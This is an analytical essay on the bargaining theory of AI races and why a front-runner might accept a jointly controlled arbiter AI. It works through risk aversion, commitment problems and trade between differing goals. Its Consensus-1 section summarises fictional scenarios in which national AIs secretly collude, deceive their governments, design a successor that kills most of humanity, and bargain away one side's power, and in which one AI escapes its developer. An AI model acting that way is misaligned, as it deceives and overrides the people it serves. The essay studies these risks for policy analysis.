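# Why a leading AI developer or state would consent to a jointly controlled arbiter AI

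## What an arbiter AI is and why the leader's consent is the hard part

An arbiter AI is an AI system that rival parties jointly build and control, with the power to judge and enforce an agreement between them. The parties might be companies developing advanced AI, or the states behind those companies. Their agreement might limit how fast each develops AI or which weapons each keeps, or it might divide in advance the wealth and power that much more capable AI could bring. No such system exists, and Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees little sign of even a conventional arms-control agreement on AI between the United States and China. Discussion of arbiter AIs therefore rests on bargaining theory, a few speculative essays and scenarios, and analogies, most obviously with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

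The power to enforce is the demanding part of the definition. An arbiter would act on its own findings, for example by cutting off a data centre or, in the strongest versions, by commanding weapons that the parties have handed over. An AI that only monitored the parties and reported violations would improve inspections, but governments would still have to decide how to respond.

People, rather than an arbiter AI, could enforce a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything. The treaty would halt the advance of dangerous AI capabilities, and monitors would track AI chips and check what the chips are doing. According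 to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), states may enforce it by imposing sanctions, restricting assets and, if nothing else works, mounting narrow cyber or military operations against the offending facilities. At each step, some government would have to decide at the time to confront a rival that may have nuclear weapons. With an arbiter, the parties would make that decision once, in advance, and could not back down later.

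An arbiter also differs from one party's own AI acting as police because it is jointly controlled, so no single party can retrain it or switch it off. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a fictional scenario from around the start of 2026, the United States offers other countries some of its computing power and access to its best model. It also gives its closest allies limited votes on the committee that oversees AI development. In return, American auditors may search the large data centres in those countries for a dangerous rival model. More than a dozen countries refuse, largely because they would still depend on Washington. Their objection is sound, since a party that owns the police can change their orders.

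### What the leader would be signing away

The leader, or front-runner, is the developer or state most likely to win if the competition runs its course, and the laggards are the rivals behind it. Winning could be worth so much because it might bring a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one party to dominate all the others. An ordinary technological lead earns money and prestige but erodes as others copy it, whereas a party with a decisive lead can stop the others from catching up.

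Experts disagree on whether AI could give anyone such a lead. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents a debate over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across all kinds of tasks, would overturn the nuclear balance. If a country with nuclear-armed submarines could still deter a country with AGI, no lead would be fully decisive, and the leader would give up much less by accepting an arbiter. Consent is harder to get from a leader that believes it can gain a decisive lead.

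In that case the same contract looks much better to the laggard than to the leader. The laggard gives up a small chance of winning in return for protection against domination, while the leader gives up a large chance of winning for protection against something it does not expect to happen. In economists' terms, the laggard has a poor outside option (the best a party can expect if it refuses the deal), while the leader's may be excellent.

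Timing makes this worse, because nobody can hold the leader to an agreement once it has a decisive advantage. The laggards therefore need the arbiter operating before then, so they have to seek the leader's consent while it still expects to reach a point where it can do without their agreement.

### Why a good bargain can still fail

None of this rules out a deal in principle. The standard argument that one should exist comes from the study of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that fighting is expensive. Suppose two parties dispute $100, and either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full amount. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 on average to each side, so both do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than $30.

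In general, let *p* be party 1's chance of victory, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the two sides' costs of fighting as fractions of the prize. Party 1 prefers any share above *p* − *c*₁ to a fight, and party 2 prefers peace as long as party 1's share stays below *p* + *c*₂. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement between those two points to war, and the width of that range is the sum of the costs. Fearon assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the prize. Powell (2006) later showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the argument holds even for gamblers and for indivisible prizes. If the parties cannot divide the prize, they can draw lots for it at the odds that war would have given them and avoid the costs of fighting.

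Under the same formula, a strong leader can demand most of the prize. If *p* is 0.95 and fighting would cost the leader 5 percent of the prize and the laggard 20 percent, the leader will accept nothing below 90 percent, while the laggard would accept even a tiny share rather than fight. A range of deals still exists, but an arbiter that guaranteed the laggard a third would fall far outside it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the model to conflict between humans and AI systems and notes that it stops being useful at the extreme. People who step on ant-hills have no reason to bargain with the ants, because they lose almost nothing in the conflict.

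Applying the argument to AI raises another problem. In Fearon's model, a deal creates a surplus by avoiding the losses of fighting. The surplus is what remains to be shared after each party has received as much as its outside option is worth to it. A leader in a technology race may hope to win without fighting, in which case it would need some other reason to accept a deal.

If good bargains nearly always exist, wars need explaining, and Fearon offers two main explanations. Parties hide their strength and bluff about it, so they may never find a bargain. Or they find one but can't trust each other to keep it, which is the commitment problem. He illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated dealing might build trust between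 merchants, but it doesn't here because the first betrayal kills its victim.

The important version for AI involves a party whose power is growing. Suppose party 1 will be much stronger next year. It would gladly promise to limit its later demands on party 2 in exchange for peace today, but both sides know that next year it will have strong reason to ask for more. Party 2 may therefore fight now, while it still has a chance. In Fearon's account, party 2 fears the peace it will have to accept once party 1 is stronger, and this can lead it to fight even if it expects no attack and reads party 1's intentions correctly.

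Powell turned this into a general condition. Two parties share a stream of benefits worth 1 per period, with a total present value of *B*, and δ is the weight they put on the next period relative to this one. At time *t* each can use force to lock in a payoff, *M*₁(*t*) or *M*₂(*t*), though force destroys part of the stream. The most that party 1 can credibly offer is everything in the current period plus whatever it could not seize for itself afterwards, or 1 + δ[*B* − *M*₁(*t*+1)]. If party 2 can lock in more than that, it fights. Rearranging the terms gives the point at which bargaining breaks down:

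δ*M*₁(*t*+1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)]

The left side measures how far power shifts towards party 1 in a single period, and the right side is the surplus from peace. If the parties are very patient and party 1's chance of victory rises once, by Δ, the condition simplifies to Δ(1 − *k*) > *k*, where *k* is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough to make every deal fail.

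A jump of that size is more plausible for AI than for population growth or steel production. Goldstein argues that AI capabilities may rise in sudden steps as computing power and data increase, or as systems improve themselves. He is writing about a contest between humans and AIs, but the same reasoning would apply to two states. The leader's promises become less credible as its prospects improve. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states would prefer a guarantee of restraint to a war, but both know that the guarantee becomes worthless once the rising state dominates.

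Powell's comparison with contract law suggests what would fix this. Two firms in a dispute will choose arbitration to save legal fees if their chances there are about as good as in court. But the ruling has to be binding, because arbitration is pointless if the loser can ignore the ruling or sue anyway. Firms can rely on courts to enforce a ruling, while rival great powers have no equivalent.

### An AI as the sheriff

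The 2026 post *Freeing Thucydides*, named after the "Thucydides trap" in which a rising power and an established one slide into war, proposes an AI as the enforcer that rivals lack. The post labels its argument speculative and credits the central idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. An enforcer that could detect and punish cheating, and could also receive rivals' secrets safely and verify them, would deal with both of Fearon's problems at once. Within a country, the state fills this role. States have occasionally built an enforcer over themselves, as when the American states handed control of their hard power to a federal government, but no global body has ever held enough force to bind rival powers. The post claims that an AI in control of weapons could plausibly come with strong guarantees that it will follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can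 offer.

Much of that claim depends on the word "plausibly", but the post describes three ways rivals might come to believe the guarantees. Their own AI systems could jointly train a successor, so that each side takes part in making the enforcer. They could inspect each other's weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Or they could hold the weights in joint custody, which would presumably keep either side from altering the system alone. The post also notes that inspecting a model's weights does not by itself reveal how it will behave, that one side could subtly sabotage the joint training, and that every means of verification must itself be verified.

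The author replies that the parties don't need certainty, only enough confidence to prefer the deal to the alternative. This is logically correct, but it settles less than it seems to, because how much confidence is enough depends on each party's alternative. A laggard about to lose everything can accept a fairly unreliable arbiter, while a leader with a good alternative will want a much more reliable one.

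The post does not really try to persuade a clear front-runner to consent. It describes two ways competition between great powers might end. One actor may outgrow the rest and become the hegemon, or, if that doesn't happen and the outcome stays uncertain, the powers may negotiate a settlement. One commenter objected that higher stakes could just as well make the uncertainty intolerable and end in catastrophe before anybody signs. The deal would also be very hard to undo. The post predicts that small agreements will ratchet towards comprehensive ones, under an enforcer that does not die and faces no outside rivals, so a leader that came to regret signing could not count on outliving the arrangement.

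### Consensus-1

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a vivid fictional example of an arbiter AI. It imagines a race between an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent. In one of the scenario's two endings, both countries build up AI-designed weapons during 2028, then agree in 2029 to replace their superintelligent AIs with a common successor, Consensus-1. The successor's official purpose is to help America, China and everyone else flourish. The two countries' AIs design it and its hardware together, and international monitors observe the replacement of the old systems.

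An appendix explains why the swap might hold without any goodwill between the parties. A side that defected when the replacement was 30 percent complete would have to fight all of its adversary's infrastructure and the 30 percent of its own that already obeyed the treaty. Hidden data centres would be risky too, because the defector's own treaty-bound machines would search for them. The deterrent grows stronger as the swap proceeds, but at 2 percent there is hardly any. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that nobody can build a treaty-bound superintelligence today, though they expect it to be easy once someone has solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.

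In this ending nobody has solved it. The American and Chinese AIs both have goals of their own, and they reached a private understanding in 2028, before each persuaded its own side to build up arms against the other. Consensus-1 is a genuine compromise between the two AIs, so it inherits their goals, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly all of humanity with biological weapons. The governments had relied on their own AIs to negotiate the deal and to design its enforcer. *Freeing Thucydides* relies on much the same arrangement. It predicts that leaders will accept a deal because AIs they already trust will make it and explain its merits.

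The enforcer works better in *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a variation on *AI 2027*. Human inspectors have to police the treaty for the first few months, with about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power shut down, while factories produce chips that can run only Consensus-1. For decades afterward, Consensus-1 faithfully enforces both a public arms-control treaty and a secret division of outer space: half for the Chinese AI, a quarter for a misaligned American AI that has escaped its developer, and a quarter for a loyal American AI representing the United States and its allies. The White House knew about the secret terms when it signed, but the Chinese government did not, and it learns too late that its own AI had bargained away its power.

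## A guaranteed share against a gamble for everything

A leader that hopes to win without fighting may still dislike the chance of losing. Risk-averse people prefer a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average payoff, which is why they insure their houses even though the premiums exceed the average loss. For the same reason, a leader might accept an arbiter that guarantees it a share over a gamble for everything.

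Write u(*x*) for how much the leader values an outcome *x*, and *p* for its chance of winning the race. It does at least as well by consenting if

u(share) ≥ *p* · u(winning) + (1 − *p*) · u(losing)

The left side is the value of what the arbiter guarantees, and the right side is the average value of racing. The smallest share that meets the condition is the certainty equivalent of the race, the guaranteed amount that the leader values as much as racing. In this simple form, the winner of a race always survives to enjoy the prize and the arbiter never fails. Later sections add the chances that a race ends in catastrophe for everyone (*q*), that the arbiter works as agreed (*a*), and that a breakout, an attempt to escape enforcement and seize dominance, succeeds (*d*).

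Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which two parties each have an even chance of ending up with 100 units of resources or 25, and whenever one gets 100 the other gets 25. Each values an amount at its square root, so extra units matter less to a party that already has many. Without an agreement, each party's prospect is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. If they agree to take 62.5 units each whatever happens, each gets √62.5, or about 7.91. The total is 125 units either way, so the whole gain comes from removing the risk. By Jensen's inequality, the same holds for any utility function that flattens as resources grow (a concave function). Fearon argues similarly that two risk-averse sides could find settlements they both preferred to war, even if fighting destroyed nothing and used up no resources.

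### The leader's price at different odds

Forethought, a research organisation, applies this to the United States and China in an example where each controls 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them is certain to gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both know this and agree on the odds. Both also value resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to them. With u(*r*) = log₁₀(*r*), winning is worth 4 and losing 0. For a side that wins with probability *p*, the gamble is therefore worth 4*p*, and its certainty equivalent is 10^(4*p*) units.

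At even odds, a guaranteed 10², or 100 units, is as good for each side as racing. An even split would give each side 5,000, fifty times that amount. Any division that gives each side at least 1 percent of the total is at least as good for both as racing, and once each has received its 100 units, the two can bargain over the remaining 9,800.

On the logarithmic scale, 5,000 units are worth 3.70 out of a possible 4, so half of the resources have about 92 percent of the value of all of them. The leader should therefore take half unless its chance of winning, *p*, is above about 0.92. The same reasoning applies to the other side, so both accept an even split for any *p* between about 0.08 and 0.92.

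At *p* = 0.9 the leader needs 3,981 units and the laggard needs 2.5. At *p* = 0.95 the leader needs 6,310, or 63 percent of the total. A leader with the same odds that cared only about average payoffs would refuse anything below 90 percent, even if it lost the equivalent of a twentieth of the prize by fighting. Risk aversion alone can therefore make the leader willing to accept an arbiter that guarantees the laggard a third of everything. This effect fades as the leader's chance of winning nears certainty. At *p* = 0.99 the leader needs 9,120 units and the surplus falls to 879, so a deal is still possible, but almost entirely on the leader's terms. Because the surplus shrinks as the odds move apart, the parties also have reasons to hurry or to wait.

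The shares each side needs depend heavily on the assumption of logarithmic utility. If both sides instead value resources in proportion to the amount, the leader needs 9,000 units at *p* = 0.9 and the laggard needs the other 1,000, which leaves no surplus. The square-root function from Forethought's smaller example falls between the two but much closer to the linear case, with the leader needing 8,118 units.

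| How the leader values resources, and what the loser keeps | Price at *p* = 0.5 | Price at *p* = 0.9 | Price at *p* = 0.99 | Highest *p* at which it takes 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, 1 unit | 100 | 3,981 | 9,120 | 0.92 |
| Logarithmic, 1,000 units | 3,162 | 7,943 | 9,772 | 0.70 |
| Square root, 1 unit | 2,550 | 8,118 | 9,803 | 0.70 |
| Linear, 1 unit | 5,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 0.50 |

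A leader with linear values might still agree to a deal if the laggard is risk-averse. At *p* = 0.9, a laggard with logarithmic values would give up its chance of winning for any guaranteed share above 2.5 units. The leader could then secure a guaranteed 9,900 units, compared with an average of 9,000 from racing. Forethought describes the same kind of trade between individuals, in which someone who doesn't mind risk profits by insuring someone who does. An arbiter on these terms would protect the laggard from ruin but give it little else.

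### How bad losing would be

The assumption that the loser keeps one unit matters as much as the shape of the curve. With logarithmic values, if the winner ends up with *W* units and the loser with *L*, the smallest guaranteed share the leader would accept is *W*^*p* × *L*^(1−*p*), where *p* is its chance of winning. At *p* = 0.9, each tenfold rise in what the loser keeps raises that minimum by about 26 percent. If the loser stayed at today's 10 units, the leader would need 5,012, so an even split of 10,000 would narrowly fail. If the loser kept 1,000 units, the leader would need 7,943 and the laggard 1,259, leaving a surplus of about 800 units, compared with 6,016 when the loser keeps one.

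The formula gives absurd results when the loser keeps almost nothing. As the loser's share approaches zero, so does the smallest guaranteed share the leader would accept, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Such a leader would give up almost anything to avoid even the smallest chance of total loss. Nuclear-armed governments don't behave like that, since they live with some risk of annihilation every day. The logarithm is a convenient way to describe a strong dislike of ruin, but the numbers it produces aren't forecasts.

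Still, the leader's motive for signing depends on *L* under any of the curves. A leader that expects a defeated country to keep its territory, wealth and self-government has little to insure against, while one that expects subjugation has a great deal. A laggard that convinces the leader it would be a generous winner therefore weakens the leader's motive for signing.

A leader whose goals need only limited resources gains almost nothing from having more, so a modest guaranteed share could satisfy it even if it had very good odds of winning everything.

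### Do leaders avoid risk?

Fearon assumes that leaders do not like all-or-nothing gambles. A leader who did, he argues, would be like a compulsive gambler, taking one bet after another until the state and the regime were gone. He doubts that many leaders have been like this, with Hitler a possible exception. But this argument depends on the bets being repeated, and a race for a decisive advantage might be a single bet, after which the winner would never have to bet again.

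Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is less comforting. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a mental reference point, and that they tend to be cautious about gains but willing to gamble to avoid a loss. McDermott's *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998) applies the theory to four cases in American foreign policy. She contrasts, for example, Britain and France, which intervened at Suez in 1956, with the United States, which stayed out.

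Case studies of this kind are hard to interpret. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, points out that choosing an uncertain course doesn't show a taste for risk, because the course may have had better prospects. He also suspects that researchers pick decisions that failed. They might well study Kennedy's invasion at the Bay of Pigs as a risky decision, but not his blockade of Cuba during the missile crisis, which worked.

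An AI leader's decision could depend on its reference point. In Forethought's example, each power has 10 units today, so a guaranteed 5,000 would be an enormous gain, and prospect theory predicts that the leader would prefer the guarantee to a gamble. But a front-runner may have come to think of all 10,000 units as its own. It would then see 5,000 as a loss of half, and racing on as a chance to avoid any loss.

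A rough calculation using the parameter estimates that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 suggests that a leader that regards the full prize as already its own would need about 5,900 guaranteed units to give up an even chance of winning everything. Forethought's leader would settle for 100. If the laggard also regarded the prize as its own, the two would need about 11,800 units between them, more than the 10,000 available.

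At *p* = 0.9 the leader would demand about 8,700. That is more than twice the logarithmic figure, but slightly below the 9,000 that a leader indifferent to risk would demand, because people also tend to overweight small probabilities, including a small chance of a terrible loss. Vis and Kuijpers (2018), in *Prospect theory and foreign policy decision-making*, complain that applications to foreign policy typically ignore this part of the theory. It matters a good deal here because the usual lesson, that leaders facing losses will gamble, fits a close race better than it fits a strong front-runner with a slim chance of disaster.

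In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, Linde and Vis (2017) tested some of this on Dutch members of parliament, using both decisions with real rewards and hypothetical political scenarios. The politicians departed from expected-utility reasoning (weighting the value of each outcome by its probability) in the direction that prospect theory predicts, though somewhat less than other people do. *How politicians make decisions under risk* similarly reports an experiment in which politicians were less cautious about gains and less inclined to gamble over losses than students were.

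*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) is less reassuring. It found that the incumbent politicians tested in Belgium, Canada and Israel were at least as prone to common errors of choice as non-politicians. Framing strongly affected how these politicians weighed risks. They were also more likely than non-politicians to keep investing in a course on which they had already spent heavily, and to stick with whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. The tendency to keep investing would work against an arbiter, since a front-runner will have spent enormous sums on its lead. The preference for the status quo could work either way, depending on whether advisers describe the race or the present balance of power as the status quo.

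The three experiments reached different conclusions about whether politicians resist these effects better than the public, but all found that politicians depart from the textbook model of choice. The stakes in such experiments are also tiny. *Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve* examined 100 actual trade disputes that the United States had started. American policymakers fought harder and held out longer when trying to prevent a loss than when seeking a gain. This is good evidence that officials treat losses and gains differently, but persisting in a trade dispute is very different from staking a country's future on one race.

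Cabinets and boards may not be a safeguard against one person's attitude to risk. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) examines how biases that favour aggressive policies, including gambling to avoid losses, carry over to small groups. In the Harvard Gazette article *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), co-author Carly Wayne said that groups may be just as likely as individuals to make hawkish decisions. Joshua Kertzer suggested in the same article that Vladimir Putin might take greater military risks because his invasion of Ukraine had gone worse than he expected, and that group deliberation was unlikely to restrain him. AI advisers may not help either. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found similar framing effects in language models, and much larger ones in military scenarios.

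Individuals also vary a lot in their willingness to take risks. In Kowert and Hermann's *Who takes risks?* (1997), some people were especially willing to take risks for gains, while others stayed cautious even when facing losses. Prospect theory predicts the opposite for both groups. The study concludes that leaders' character and how they frame a conflict both matter.

Attitudes to risk may also vary with a state's form of government. Weitsman and Shambaugh (2002), in *International Systems, Domestic Structures, and Risk*, found that democracies were more risk-averse, while states moving from autocracy to democracy took more risks. But they relied on a measure that O'Neill had already criticised. It counts a state as risk-averse if its policies keep other states' expected gain from attacking it close to the minimum. O'Neill objects that a state may be close to the minimum through luck, because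 the policies it wanted anyway happen to be safe.

Evidence on firms is more indirect. O'Neill describes how MacCrimmon and Wehrung (1986) gave business executives fictitious memos from a boss and asked how they would handle the problem. The wider research O'Neill cites found that people are fairly consistent within one kind of risk, such as money, but less so across kinds. A founder's record of bold investments is therefore weak evidence of how the founder would treat a risk of losing to a hostile state.

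Investors can spread their money across many companies, so they usually want each one to pursue the highest average return. An investor with large stakes in both the leader and its closest rival is already partly insured against either one losing, and so would value a guaranteed share less than a founder with everything in one company.

### Whether a state has a utility function

Forethought's model treats a country as a single mind with a smooth curve for valuing "units of resources". O'Neill's objection to this sort of model is that calling a curve concave means that equal additions bring less and less benefit, which makes sense only if the additions really are equal. Dollars and square kilometres can be added in equal amounts, but a government deciding on a treaty usually cares about several things, such as safety, prestige and domestic support, that have no common unit.

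Even a good unit doesn't settle whether someone is risk-averse, because there may be several good units. O'Neill imagines someone who invests $10,000 for ten years at an uncertain interest rate *i*. If this person values the rate at *i*^(3/2), the curve of value against the rate bends upwards, and the investor counts as risk-seeking. But the rate determines the final sum, and the curve of value against that sum bends downwards. The same preferences about the same decision therefore count as risk-averse when the unit is money.

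Forethought's leader can also be described in both ways. It is strongly risk-averse if resources are measured in units, but exactly risk-neutral if they are measured in powers of ten, since each further power adds the same value. It behaves the same way under either description, including in how it responds to the offer of an arbiter.

The consent condition survives the objection because it needs only the leader's valuation of three outcomes: winning, losing and the deal. Solving it for *p* gives

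*p** = [u(share) − u(losing)] / [u(winning) − u(losing)]

This is the chance of winning above which the leader would rather race. The last column of the table gives it for an even split. The formula contains no unit of resources, and in principle an adviser could find the number by asking a president how sure of victory they would have to be to turn down the deal. O'Neill himself uses critical probabilities of this kind. When two parties face the same gamble and the same sure alternative, the more risk-averse one needs a higher chance of winning to gamble.

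This defense can show that one leader is more risk-averse than another, but it gives no grounds for saying that states in general are risk-averse. Factions within a government may also have quite different critical probabilities, so the state as a whole may have no stable one. None of the experiments on politicians measured a critical probability for anything resembling a contest over world dominance.

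O'Neill also offers a second definition, which suits governments better because it deals with several goods at once. Someone who would like both a sports car and a speedboat can choose between two gambles. The first gives an even chance of both or neither. The second gives one item for certain, with a coin toss to decide which. Each gamble offers the car half the time and the boat half the time, so it doesn't matter which the person likes better. A risk-averse person takes the second gamble, which means that

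u(car) + u(boat) > u(both) + u(neither)

Suppose the two goods are national safety and dominance over rivals. A race offers a chance of both and a risk of neither, whereas an arbiter offers safety without dominance. If a government wants dominance mainly to keep the country safe, dominance adds little once safety is guaranteed. Such a government is risk-averse in O'Neill's sense and has good reason to consider an arbiter. But a government that wants to remake the world may see little point in safety without the power to do so, and it might reject even a very secure share.

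## Leaders whose goals need only part of the resources

A risk-averse leader has a motive to share only while it might lose. If it is certain to win, it will keep everything, because even the last of the 10,000 units is worth a little to it. Some goals, however, can be almost completely fulfilled with limited resources. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, call such values resource-satiable. A government that wants only long, safe and prosperous lives for its citizens might achieve this with a small part of what advanced AI could produce. A goal such as owning as many galaxies as possible is insatiable, because more resources would always advance it further.

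Suppose a leader's utility rises by one for each unit of resources up to 1,000 and then stays flat. As before, the winner of the race ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with one. If the leader's chance of winning is *p* = 0.99, its expected utility from racing is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1, or just over 990, so it will accept any guaranteed share above about 990 units. At *p* = 1, it is indifferent between a guaranteed 1,000 units and the 10,000 it would get by racing.

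An economist would also call this leader risk-averse, because its utility curve flattens. But the smallest share that a leader with logarithmic values would accept rises towards the whole prize as victory becomes certain, while the satiable leader never requires more than 1,000 units. If the laggard has the same modest goals, the two need only 1,001 units between them to do as well as they would by racing, whatever the odds. This leaves a surplus of nearly 9,000 units even when the leader is certain to win.

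However, that surplus doesn't give the leader a reason to make a deal. At *p* = 0.99, the best deal would raise the satiable leader's utility only from 990 to 1,000, and at *p* = 1 no deal would raise it at all. If a failed arbiter would leave the leader as badly off as losing the race, the leader should consent only if the arbiter is at least as likely to work as the leader is to win. A larger share can't make up for a less reliable arbiter, because the leader has no use for the extra resources.

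The result also depends on the curve being almost perfectly flat. Suppose each unit above 1,000 adds a hundredth as much value as each unit below it. At *p* = 0.9 this hardly matters, and the leader would accept 981 units. At *p* = 0.99 it would need about 8,910, because the 9,000 units above the first 1,000 are worth 90 to it, while the remaining risk of defeat reduces its expected value by only about 11.

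| How the leader values resources | Price at *p* = 0.9 | Price at *p* = 0.99 | Price at *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat above 1,000 units | 900 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Nearly flat above 1,000 units | 981 | 8,911 | 10,000 |
| Logarithmic | 3,981 | 9,120 | 10,000 |
| Linear | 9,000 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

### Generosity without an arbiter

A satiable leader that is sure of winning needs some other reason to share, and mild generosity might be enough. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that spending 0.1 percent of its GDP on foreign aid would give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. Whether it gave 0.1 percent or 10 percent might then matter much less than whether it gave anything. They call this minimal generosity epsilon-magnanimity, after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. In another of their examples, 5 percent of world GDP would be enough to give everyone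 $40,000 a year. This would require the world economy to double about six times, to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size.

Bostrom and colleagues offer this as a standard for judging policies and do not predict that leaders will meet it. They also limit it to values that nobody directly opposes and that lose out only because resources are scarce. A laggard's wish for independence may not qualify. Feeding the laggard's population would take almost none of the leader's resources, but the leader may object to the laggard keeping an army or a rival ideology, however few resources that would take.

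Even a generous leader may see no need for an arbiter. Bostrom and colleagues describe two ways to reach an epsilon-magnanimous future: many actors could each keep some influence, or one extremely powerful actor could happen to be generous. A leader that trusts its own good intentions may prefer to win first and give afterwards, because it would still be free to change its mind. That freedom is why the laggard would object to the arrangement. The leader would give it up only if it wanted something in return or feared what its own successors might do with it.

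### Trading between different goals

The leader may get something in return if the two parties want different things. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, racing animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of winning and imposing its values. If each values winning at 100 and losing at 0, racing has an expected value of 50. Suppose they agree instead to remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, beginning with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the large animals don't depend on. Each side might value this outcome at about 60, more than the 50 it expects from racing, because each concedes things that matter little to it.

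This kind of trade can help even parties that don't mind risk. In another of Tomasik's examples, one faction wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to fill it with happy minds. The paperclip faction needs planets for their iron and carbon, and the other needs stars for energy, so both do better by trading planets for stars than they would if each took a random share of everything.

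Pairing a satiable party with an insatiable one can work even better. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a case in which most people want a pleasant, fairly familiar utopia, while a smaller group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the smaller group every other reachable galaxy, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. An insatiable leader should therefore welcome a satiable rival, which would accept a small share, as a risk-averse one would. At *p* = 0.99, a laggard that needs only 1,000 units would settle for about 11.

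But these gains shrink as the leader's position improves. Tomasik works through a case in which the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning. He uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. The ecologists' expected value rises from 80 to about 88, and the welfarists' from 20 to about 34. If the ecologists' chance of winning were 99 percent, their value would rise only from 99 to about 99.6. A leader certain to win could take both the planets and the stars, so it could gain only from something that force can't obtain, such as a rival's willing cooperation.

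Some pairs of goals leave little room for trade. If one side wants only paperclips and the other only staples, and neither minds risk, Tomasik notes that a guaranteed two-thirds of the resources is worth the same to each side as a two-thirds chance of getting them all. *Convergence and Compromise* considers "hybrid goods" that serve both sides at once, such as a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. It argues that these are unlikely to help much when each side values resources linearly and has exacting ideas about how to use them. Having similar goals can even make trade harder. Two people who both care most about worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Two governments that each want to lead the world also have similar goals that conflict.

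Goods that everyone values are an exception. In an example from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future*, a million people each own a galaxy. Each person values a galaxy of simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy of "consensium", which consists of happy, flourishing people, and both values increase linearly with resources. If everyone spends their galaxy on consensium, each person gets a million galaxies of it, which makes them a thousand times better off than if everyone had simulated themselves.

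This argument depends on having many parties, so it offers little support for an arbiter between two powers. With only two equal owners, each would have to value the shared good more than half as much as its private good. A leader with a 90 percent chance of winning everything would have to value the shared good more than 90 percent as much.

### Appetites that grow with wealth

Whether a leader's goals are satiable may depend on what money can buy. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* raised this difficulty early on. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of the book's discussion of collaboration, fair outcomes may be easier to agree on than people expect because humans get diminishing returns from resources. These returns may diminish less in future, for example if resources buy extra time instead of entertainments that nobody has time to enjoy.

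*Convergence and Compromise* goes further, arguing that as people grow richer, they satisfy their ordinary wants and spend more on whichever wants diminish most slowly. These may be altruistic, but someone might also value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies for their own sake. Tomasik, by contrast, expects many egoists to be content with one immortal copy of themselves, or perhaps five or ten for backup. Both are guesses about what people would want in circumstances nobody has experienced, so neither deserves much confidence. But the nearly flat curve in the table shows that even a weak want of the slowly diminishing kind can dominate a strong leader's decision.

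A few agents might prefer the gamble. Tomasik imagines one that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. If *M* is all the matter available, an even chance of getting it all is worth *M*²/2, while a guaranteed half is worth (*M*/2)², or *M*²/4. This agent would give up the even chance only for a guaranteed share of at least about 71 percent. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

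The behavior of today's billionaires is weak evidence that people still value wealth beyond their own needs. *Convergence and Compromise* puts billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion. At a 5 percent return, they could spend $800 billion a year without reducing their capital, but they give away around $50 billion, or 6 percent of that. If money beyond their own needs were worthless to them, they would lose nothing by giving it away, so the low figure suggests they still value it. But much of this wealth consists of shares that carry control of companies, and some owners intend to give later. A desire for control explains the low giving at least as well as an unlimited desire to consume.

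*Convergence and Compromise* points out that people who bargain now may get most of what they want from goods they soon have enough of, but once they are very rich, they will care mainly about goods they always want more of. A leader might therefore trade away its claim to the remaining 9,000 units for little today. A far-sighted leader would demand terms that reflect what it expects to want later.

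### When the rival's gain is a loss

Positional goods are valuable because other people have less of them. Examples include high rank and military superiority. *Convergence and Compromise* also gives the example of wanting to own more galactic-scale art installations than a cosmic rival. Doubling what both parties have doesn't help satisfy such a desire.

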